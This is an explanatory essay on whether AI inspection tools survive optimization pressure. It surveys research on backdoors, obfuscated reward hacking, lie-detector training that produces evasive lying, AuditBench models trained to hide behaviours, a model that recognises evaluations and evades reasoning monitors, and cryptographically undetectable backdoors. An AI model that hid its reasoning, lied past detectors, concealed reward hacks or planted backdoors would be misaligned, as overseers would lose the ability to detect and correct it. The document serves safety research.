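Developers put the weakest pressure on a tool when they train several models, inspect them all and discard the ones the tool flags. Discarding can't create a hidden flaw, because training is already over. It only raises the share of remaining flaws that are hidden. A team that keeps changing its training recipe until a model passes inspection is also discarding models, even if the team doesn't think of it that way.

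Training on the tool's output puts stronger pressure on the model. The tool's score becomes part of the reward, and each update moves the weights toward whatever makes the tool less likely to flag the model. Thousands of these updates amount to a search, guided by the kind of step-by-step feedback that makes adversarial examples easy to find. The search can end at a sound model or at a flawed one whose flaws the tool misses. If both get the same score, the tool's output does not steer training toward the sound one.

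A model that knows or suspects it is being inspected, and has a reason to pass, can also adjust its behavior without any feedback from the tool. Item 31 of Yudkowsky's list describes an AI system that chooses its visible outputs to deceive people, including about whether it understands its own situation. Whether a model does this depends on its abilities and motives, and it could happen even if the developers never used the tool in training.

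### An example with 100 models

Suppose a developer trains 100 models. Sixty are sound, 36 have a flaw that the inspection tool can detect, and 4 have a flaw that the tool misses. The developer can discard the 36 flagged models or retrain them until the tool stops flagging them. Suppose retraining fixes three quarters of the flagged models and leaves the other quarter with a flaw that the tool no longer detects.

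| | Sound | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before inspection | 60 | 36 | 4 | 40% |
| After discarding the flagged models | 60 | 0 | 4 | 6% |
| After retraining the flagged models | 87 | 0 | 13 | 13% |

After either treatment, a model picked at random is much less likely to be flawed. But the tool, which initially caught 36 of the 40 flawed models (90%), now passes every model. Running it again can't help the developer find the 4 or 13 flawed models that remain.

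More generally, let v be the share of models with a visible flaw, h the share with a hidden one, and q the share of retrained models that hide their flaw. Then

share flawed after discarding = h / (1 − v)

share flawed after retraining = h + q × v

In the example, retraining gives the worse result if q is above 6.25%, which is also the share of flawed models among the 64 that passed the first inspection. Retrained models lower the quality of the group if they are flawed more often than the models that passed without retraining.

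The 40% starting point can also mislead, because it is the right comparison only for a developer who would otherwise have released models without inspecting them. For a developer who would never have released a flagged model, retraining raises the risk from 6% to 13% but yields 100 usable models instead of 64. A developer who can afford only one large training run may not realistically be able to discard the result, which makes retraining tempting.

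The figures in the example are invented. The two that matter most are q, which may vary with the tool and the training method, and the share of flaws that the tool catches before anyone optimizes against it.

### Finding planted flaws without pressure

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, measured how well inspection tools find flaws in a network that nobody has trained to hide them. They planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier by altering a small part of its training data. Four responded to a small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Another four responded to a change in the style of the whole image, such as giving it the texture of jellybeans. The rest responded to ordinary objects, such as a fork that could make the network answer "cicada". The pasted pictures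 and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the ordinary objects 31% to 43% of the time.

The researchers first tested 16 feature-attribution tools on images that already contained a pasted trigger, which a real inspector would not have. Even so, most of the tools struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine tools that construct an image of the trigger from the network alone, including several forms of feature visualization. Ten groups of 100 people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. People using the best tool chose correctly 47% of the time on average, while those using the worst did no better than the 12.5% expected from random guessing. The group that saw all the images scored 49%, which was not a statistically significant improvement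 on the best tool.

Recognition rates for individual triggers varied widely around these averages. With the best tool, 98% of people recognized the fork and 99% recognized a sandwich, but only 1% recognized a jaguar-skin style. None of the tools worked reliably on style triggers. Pictures of individual neurons inside the network helped less than pictures of the output for the wrong label, probably because a trigger activates many neurons together and those neurons also respond to many other things.

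The conditions were generous, because the tools started from the wrong label the backdoor produced and people only had to recognize a trigger in a short list. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. Their results also show that research on attacks can help inspectors, since the most successful tools came from work on adversarial examples. These tools find triggers by searching for image features that fool the network.

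A tool that misses half of the planted flaws will leave many undetected even if developers only use it to discard models, so its failure is not in itself evidence that anything has learned to evade it. To show the effect of optimization pressure, an experiment has to compare the tool's performance with and without that pressure.

### Networks built to mislead a visualization

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) changed a network by hand so that its feature visualizations would show something unrelated to what the network did with real photographs. In one case, a neuron still responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization showed a donut. In others, the researchers swapped the visualizations of a whole layer's neurons or replaced them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique,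 on a different network, they made all 512 visualizations in one layer nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

This is possible because the tool builds images that don't look like photographs. A network can therefore respond to them completely differently than to the images it processes in use.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a company might one day manipulate a model this way to get it past a regulator's audit, but they say this may rarely be plausible. They assumed that the manipulator could change anything in the network, while the auditor had to use a fixed tool and settings. They also altered the network's architecture, so an auditor who examined the added components as well as the pictures might have noticed the manipulation. The experiment also doesn't show that training would produce such a network by itself, and as Shlegeris noted, a deceptive model that training never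 produces does no harm.

Geirhos and colleagues also checked ordinary networks. If a visualization of "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, the network should process it in much the same way as a photograph of a cat. Their conference poster reports that in a standard network, the activations for visualizations differed greatly from those for photographs through the first two thirds of the layers. They conclude that the tool is best for suggesting hypotheses, which an inspector then has to confirm by other means. A tool can therefore mislead even when nobody has manipulated the network, and an adversary can make it much more misleading.

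### Penalizing written reasoning

Two companies have described what happened when training put pressure on a language model's written reasoning. Both cases involve reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. A model may write that it plans to take the shortcut, so it is tempting to penalize the plan.

In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a monitor read a model's reasoning during training and penalized the model whenever the reasoning indicated a plan to hack. Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor, a result known as obfuscated reward hacking. Baker's coauthors included Aleksander Mądry, whose group developed the standard form of adversarial training, and Wojciech Zaremba,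 who cowrote the paper that named adversarial examples. The study directly links research on image attacks to research on inspection, although it came much too late to have shaped the theorists' original expectation.

The second case comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

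A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. Suppose hacks rose by 26%, as the suspicious features of the solutions did. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reward process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training directly on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. It is less clear that this also caused the increase in hacking, since models can learn more shortcuts as training continues. The monitor was still useful, because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. As in the retraining example, some flaws were no longer visible,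 but here there was no overall improvement to offset that loss.

Training can also make written reasoning more informative. *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel and Turpin, 2025) describes an experiment at the company Scale in which questions contained hints pointing to the answer that would earn a reward, even when that answer was wrong. One such hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. Ordinary models learned to choose A, but their reasoning usually made up a case for A without mentioning the professor. The researchers trained other models to state in their reasoning when such hints influenced their answers. These models also learned to exploit hints, but their reasoning almost always disclosed it, including for kinds of hint that this training had not covered.

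In the OpenAI study, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving something out of its reasoning. In the Scale experiment, training rewarded the model for admitting shortcuts and did not punish it for what it admitted. This made the shortcuts easier for a monitor to catch but didn't improve the models' behavior. A developer would still have to address the shortcuts, and if they did so by penalizing the admissions, the incentive to omit them would return.

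### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave tested what happens when a detector that reads a model's activations influences its training. Reading activations might seem safer than reading text, because a model can easily write one thing while computing another. Their experiment gives the most detailed picture so far of when a model becomes honest and when it only learns to get past the detector.

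The researchers built a collection of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a fault has caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable content to underage users. The company's chief financial officer asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer reports the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that overall use has risen by 12%. They counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted information given to the model.

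The researchers imagined a developer with two groups of data labelers. The expensive labelers can recognize the lies, while the cheap ones can't and prefer the deceptive answers. The developer has the expensive group label 5% of the examples and uses those to train a detector, which reads activations from a middle layer of a language model. The detector then checks the remaining answers and sends suspicious ones to the expensive group. The researchers simulated all of these judgments by assigning a fixed value of 2 to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth, and −1 to a lie that it caught. With these values, labelers would choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

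The setup tempts the model to lie, but only if it can tell which lies will succeed. If the detector catches a share p of all lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector has an average value of

2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p

Since the truth is always worth 1, such lies are worth more than the truth only when p is below one third. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the average lie was worth 0.29. Yet after training, one model lied in 93% of its answers. Almost all of these answers scored below the detector's threshold, so training had steered the model toward the kinds of lie that the detector missed. The detector's average performance on ordinary lies poorly predicted its performance on lies that training had selected to evade it.

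The same training method, used with a better detector that caught 95% of lies, produced a model that lied in only 8% of its answers. When the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%, the share of deceptive answers jumped to more than 85%.

The training method also mattered. The models above learned by trying several answers to each question and seeing which ones got a high reward. The researchers also used direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and never tries its own. A model trained this way has few chances to discover which lies the detector misses. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the model lied in 15% of its answers, and the share stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. As detectors got worse, lying increased gradually instead of jumping.

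The researchers also varied a penalty that keeps a model's answers close to those of the model it started from. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying down toward zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of the answers were deceptive and undetected, and the answers became repetitive and formulaic. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies. This penalty is a standard part of training, usually thought of as a way to prevent nonsense, but here it also limited how far training could search for answers that evaded the detector.

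In the model that lied 93% of the time, many lies scored well above truthful answers, though still below the threshold used in training. An inspector could have caught them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Training pushed the lies' scores down only far enough to get them under the threshold, whereas the 100-model example assumes that a flaw is either visible or invisible.

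Several features of the experiment limit what it can establish about inspection in general. The detector always read the activations of the original model as it processed an answer, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote, not by disguising its own internal computation. The detector also responded partly to wording, which the model could exploit. The language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had already been trained to be honest. The experiment also assumed that the labelers preferred lies.

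The effect of scale is also uncertain. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend across three model sizes. They note that detectors tend to work better on larger models, but they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. When they gave the training process more accurate information about the rewards, the models generally lied more at the same detection rate. So a more capable learner may need a more accurate detector to end up equally honest.

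A team can train a model against a detector without intending to. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving labelers an alarm for possible lies has this effect, because the labels then depend on the alarm and the model learns from the labels. They expect developers to adopt such methods because expert labels are expensive.

Other researchers have used internal signals to try to improve model behavior. Cundy and Gleave cite work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who used a probe that detects sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. Their system generated several answers, subtracted a penalty based on the probe from each answer's score, and chose the answer with the highest result. This reduced sycophancy. Because the penalty affected only the choice among finished answers, the method was closer to discarding flagged models than to retraining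 them.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) goes further and puts probes into the reward itself to reduce false statements. One pair of probes finds and classifies names or facts that a model has probably made up. The model then tries to correct or withdraw them, and separate probes evaluate whether each attempt succeeded. The method uses the model's own internal representation of a mistake as a source of supervision that takes few resources. This is an example of the optimization Yudkowsky warned about, but it targets false statements, which people can often check independently, rather than hidden intentions.

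The lie-detector experiments thus support the mechanism in item 27 but not the idea that it always dominates. Both effects that Yudkowsky named occurred, and the developers' choices determined which was larger. The final share of lies ranged from 8% to 93%, whereas in the 100-model example the share of retrained models that hide a flaw was fixed at a quarter.

### Auditing models trained not to confess

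In an audit, an investigator examines a model without knowing what is wrong with it, which is closer to real inspection than a test of one tool on one known flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models built for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some, such as flattering users, appear in many conversations, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, may appear only when a particular topic comes up.

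The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the behavior. At first, many of the models readily admitted their behavior when asked. So the researchers ran an automated search for questions that drew out confessions, and trained the models to answer those questions without revealing the behavior. In a stronger version of this training, they also penalized the original confessions. Combining the two ways of planting a behavior with the two versions of concealment training gave four models for each behavior.

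The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behavior. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The table gives some of the average success rates.

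| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and records of conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and a helper that starts the model's answers in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Chat and a helper that has the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
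| Chat and a helper that has the model continue many ordinary texts | 58.0% |

The three best tools use another language model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses, without examining the inspected model's internals. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The other language model therefore helped mostly by widening the search, just as restarting an image attack from many random points makes it more likely to succeed.

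The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. Among models that had learned from conversations, the difference was less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that helped the investigator with easier models often made it less successful with models that had received the stronger concealment training.

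The stronger training rewarded models for not confessing in conversation, but did not directly reward them for evading the tools that read activations. The results therefore suggest that training a model against one form of inspection can make others less useful. They don't show whether the relevant information disappeared from the activations or only became harder for the investigator to use.

The second explanation is plausible because the investigator agent often failed to use good evidence. When the researchers tested the tools separately, they found that some produced accurate clues that did not lead to more successful investigations. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not separate useful clues from irrelevant ones, or saw the right evidence without forming the right hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools. Evaluating only a tool's output can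 therefore overestimate what inspection will achieve, even if the model is not trying to evade it.

How the behavior was planted also made a large difference. With the best tool, the agent identified the behavior in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents, under either version of concealment training. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned the behavior from demonstrations and received the stronger version. A laboratory that tested its tools only on models trained with documents would have greatly overestimated them. Carlini and Wagner warned against testing image defenses only on MNIST for the same reason.

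### Models that expect inspection

In these experiments, either the researchers built in the flaws or training directly rewarded the evasion. None of the results depends on a model recognizing that it is under inspection and deciding to hide something. There is less evidence about models that anticipate inspection, and most of it concerns their capabilities rather than their goals.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's report about the model of that name, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model recognizes evaluations much more often than earlier models did. He considers it unclear how much this affects its behavior, because the evidence is mixed. Google could not rule out that, without further safeguards, the model was approaching a threshold for the ability to undermine or evade human oversight. When it has a reason to, the model can often get past a monitor that reads its written reasoning,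 but it then does worse on hard tasks. Written reasoning may thus be more reliable as evidence about difficult plans, because a model has trouble carrying those out without writing them down.

A model could develop such an ability without being trained directly against the monitor. Google avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, and Mowshowitz thinks practices like Google's have not yet applied enough pressure to seriously damage the monitoring of written reasoning. He thinks this monitoring is getting harder anyway, partly because models can do more without writing anything down, and possibly because other parts of training apply indirect pressure.

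Developers may also fail to notice this ability when it appears. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over the content of its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test that measures such control did not exist yet. A model with this ability may not use it to deceive anyone, but an inspector who finds nothing suspicious in its reasoning has less reason to be reassured.

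Yudkowsky would not expect experiments on present models to settle the matter. He argues that some problems will appear only at higher capability, and that others may come back after developers seem to have fixed them. He thinks training against a bad behavior in a simple test environment would produce patches that fail in a much more intelligent system. The experiments so far can show how the known mechanisms work in weaker systems and whether particular tools already fail there, but they can't refute his argument.

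Mowshowitz quotes a passage of Argon's reasoning in which the model considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, but decided against it because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model behaved well, but its stated reason was that people might find out, which a test of behavior alone would not have shown. The mathematicians in Christiano's story about aliens also did good work out of fear of the consequences.

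## What inspection can and cannot guarantee in theory

An experiment can show that one inspection tool fails on one model, but a better tool might succeed. A theorem can rule out success for every tool that runs in a reasonable time, including tools nobody has invented yet. The strongest theorems about what inspection cannot do come from cryptographers, who have long worked on hiding secrets from people who can read everything except a key.

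### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays another company to train a classifier, such as a bank that wants a model to approve or refuse loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own records. But a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the amount requested, and sell the use of it to applicants.

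Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from one that honest training would have produced. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. They gave one construction that defeats inspectors who can only query the model, and another that defeats inspectors who can read all its weights.

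The construction that hides a backdoor from queries works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The trainer adds a signature checker to the network, which reads one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker determines the output. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the backdoored model behaves like the original in ordinary testing. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find a single input on which the two classifiers differ, even by studying the weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

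An inspector who reads the weights might still notice the signature checker, which this construction does not hide. Christiano's hypothetical model that is triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 would likewise contain a mechanism for checking them.

The construction against inspectors who read the weights applies to a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by fixed random weights and takes the cosine of the result. Training adjusts only the output layer, which computes a weighted sum of the cosines, and the sign of the sum decides the label. The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the customer's data, but replaces the random weights with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine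 and of the sum, so the label flips.

Anyone who could efficiently tell these numbers from truly random ones could also solve certain lattice problems, whose difficulty is the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Its proof relies on a different assumption, that a pattern planted in random data is hard to find. Both proofs hold even if the inspector has the training data as well as the weights. But the cosine backdoor is easy to copy, because the trainer adds the same key to every input. Someone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to recover the key.

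These results also limit what anyone can certify. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers but has an undetectable backdoor. A dishonest trainer can then produce a classifier with an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient algorithm can tell it from a robust one. An efficient certifier that never approves these fragile classifiers must therefore reject almost all the robust ones too, since otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart.

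Certificates for image classifiers are consistent with this, because they cover either networks trained to be easy to certify or a vote among a network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, not the network itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest such a vote as a remedy, since it neutralizes any backdoor that relies on small enough changes to the input, even if the trainer was malicious. But a trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

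Customers could also supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm. This would take the trainer considerably more work than honest training, and would not protect a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. A little further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a layer to any network so that the network still computes the same function, but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the loss.

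### A game between an attacker and a defender

A customer who cannot detect a backdoor in advance might still recognize the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this easier task at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They defined a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which must belong to an agreed class of functions.
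2. Chance picks a trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share e of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on other inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

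Defense is possible because the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has chosen f. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f with an exception at the trigger and an f* with its exception at a different input instead. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one exception, somewhere other than the input being checked.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the richness of the class of functions. The usual measure is the VC dimension, v, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

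the larger of 1/2 and 1 − C × v × e

where C stays between two fixed positive numbers. The defender wins almost every time if e is much smaller than 1/v.

The winning strategy is to predict what the function would answer if the attacker had not changed it. Suppose v is 100 and the attacker may change the function's answer on one input in a million. The defender runs the function on 200,000 random inputs, which have at most a 20% chance of including one with a changed answer. A learning algorithm uses these answers to predict the answer on the suspicious input. If none of the sampled answers were changed, the prediction is wrong at most 0.05% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with new samples and reports a backdoor if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. This strategy wins more than 99.8% of games. But if the attacker may change the answer on one input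 in 100, they can use a distribution over just 100 inputs with unrelated labels, so the defender cannot use the other labels to detect that one was changed.

The general version of this learning algorithm takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead. Some other classes are easier to defend than to learn.

Decision trees show how a defender can use a function's internal structure. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. Suppose the tree has at most 100 leaves and the attacker may change the answer on one input in a trillion. To affect so few inputs, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree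 or the backdoored one. A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree less than 0.01% of the time. The defender can therefore count the questions the tree asks and reject the input if there are 20 or more. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses how the function computed its answer and needs no other inputs.

The method does not extend easily to other kinds of function. For logical formulas, a defender might look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives each possible combination on at least one in eight random inputs. An equivalent formula contains a part that is almost never active, so the defender might have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

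### How obfuscation defeats the defender

Christiano and colleagues also proved that a defender with limited time can lose a game that a defender with unlimited time would almost certainly win. The proof covers the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size and uses indistinguishability obfuscation.

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Suppose one program calculates 7 × 8 as it would any other product, while another of the same size checks for that input and returns a stored answer of 56. Both programs give the same output on every input. After indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two it has been given, so an inspector cannot tell whether 7 × 8 gets special treatment. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

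To win the game, the attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key, and releases an obfuscated version as f. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a modified key that works for every other input but reveals nothing about the right answer for the trigger. The attacker then writes a backdoored program that uses this modified key and stores the wrong answer for the trigger, and obfuscates that program also.

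Suppose a program uses the modified key but stores the right answer. It behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program f* only in one stored bit, and the modified key gives no clue to what that bit should be. The defender therefore cannot efficiently tell f from f*. Someone who had kept the original key could find the backdoor immediately by calculating the right answer and comparing it with the stored one.

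### What ordinary training might produce

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it sees signs of training and stops cooperating when it doesn't. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because its computation is hard to untangle.

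The positive results are also hard to apply to deceptive alignment. They rely on the trigger being drawn at random, but a deceptive model's trigger comes from its architecture and training data. Relearning the function from its own outputs is also less promising if a similar learning process caused the deception. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defenses, which might identify the part of the network that detects whether it is in training.

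Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorems have a similar gap. They cover networks whose hidden layer stays random, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive repeated gradient descent.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can act only through training data. Suppose an attacker labels some training examples according to a secret rule, and the model learns to misbehave whenever the rule applies. The training procedure has then learned the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Training therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

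Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger and knows that they are examples, so it covers reconstructing the rule but not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also leaves out attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' trainer does. It does not rule out a model that develops a trigger from its general knowledge, as in the RSA-2048 example, because that rule never enters through the labels.

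The negative theorems therefore rule out an efficient inspector that works on every possible network. They leave open whether inspection can work on the networks that training produces, as Shlegeris's argument about rare deceptive models shows.

### Explanations weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has responded by looking for something between a proof and a test. It has described this as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, with formal verification. A proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might combine, which is why interval bounds become so loose in deep networks. Someone making a heuristic argument instead assumes that quantities are unrelated until a connection is pointed out, and arrives at a best guess rather than a guaranteed bound.

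Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about one time in (ln N)², which is often enough for the pairs never to run out. But n + 2 is always odd when n is odd, so taking this into account changes the estimate. People can thus improve the argument as they notice more structure, and it is useful before anyone has a proof.

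Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gave an example in 2026 of how such an estimate differs from sampling. Each whole number up to 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so its value is −1. The task is to estimate the average of these values.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their values sum to 40. Sampling treats them as representative:

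sampling estimate = 40 / 1,000 = 0.04

A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the two values are equally common and that the value of one number tells us nothing about another. The checked numbers contribute 40 to the total, and the best guess for all the others is zero:

mechanistic estimate = 40 / 2^30 ≈ 0.00000004

The mechanistic estimate is much more accurate if its assumptions are right. The sum of a thousand coin flips, scored as +1 and −1, is typically about 32 away from zero, so a sum of 40 is unsurprising. The average of 2^30 flips is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, a thousand times smaller than the typical error from a sample of 1,000. But Winer notes that the estimator could perform terribly if an assumption is false. If the thousand values had summed to 900, the estimator would still put the average near zero until someone supplied a reason for the imbalance.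 ARC is betting that such a reason always exists, which it calls the no-coincidence principle.

Mathematicians proved long ago that +1 and −1 balance out in the long run. As Winer notes, they have not proved the independence assumption, and ARC does not necessarily expect that they ever will.

### Matching random sampling

For rare disasters, an estimate that uses the model's structure could require far fewer tests than one based on random sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold together. If each condition has a one-in-a-million chance, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Measuring this with random inputs would take about 10^18 tests, but someone who knew the structure could measure each condition separately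 with about 3 million tests in total.

ARC wants to use such estimates in a version of Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training. An adversary would search for a distribution of inputs on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, and developers would train the model to lower that estimate.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is possible in general. For every network design, there should be an estimator that takes a network's weights and an "explanation" of their structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people may not be able to understand it. For any tolerance t, the estimator should

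- take no longer than running the network about 1/t² times,
- have an average squared error of at most t² × the variance of the network's output, and
- be mechanistic, meaning that it never assumes that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior.

With t = 0.01, for example, the estimator must do at least as well as 10,000 random samples in about the same time. An explanation could satisfy this version by stating the average, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. The principle is still not a precise mathematical conjecture, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

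The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to match sampling because it expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. So far, its best results are for networks with random weights, which need no explanation because they contain no learned structure, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*.

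*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beat random sampling on random networks at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates the average, the spread and finer details of the distribution at each layer in turn. Its advantage grew as the outcome became rarer. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), traces the basic algorithm to 2022 but credits the new goal of beating sampling with the improvements that made it accurate. ARC has since offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

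Trained networks have been much harder. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compared two ways of estimating how often a small language model produces a rare word. One searches for inputs that lead to the word, then corrects for the bias this introduces. The other, closer to the ideas of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), extrapolates from the distribution of the model's activations. The search method did better, and *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, notes that both beat plain sampling. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for attempts to explain a network completely.

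### Watching structure form during training

Even if every network has a good explanation, that explanation may be hard to find. Winer concedes that if a finished network were cryptographically obfuscated, analyzing its weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's way around this is to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it appears. Similarly, a defender in the backdoor game who had seen the original key could easily have found the backdoor.

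The Alignment Research Center states this as a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that observes the same run and builds up an explanation in comparable time. If explaining takes as long as training, the total compute time doubles.

Winer describes a process in which developers would monitor training, convert the structures they find into advice for an estimator, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. If the model learned a scientific fact that no human knows, the advice would include that fact, so the estimator could detect a harmful plan that depended on it. This is meant to solve the problem in ARC's diamond-vault report, where a reporter limited to human concepts misses tampering that humans could not understand.

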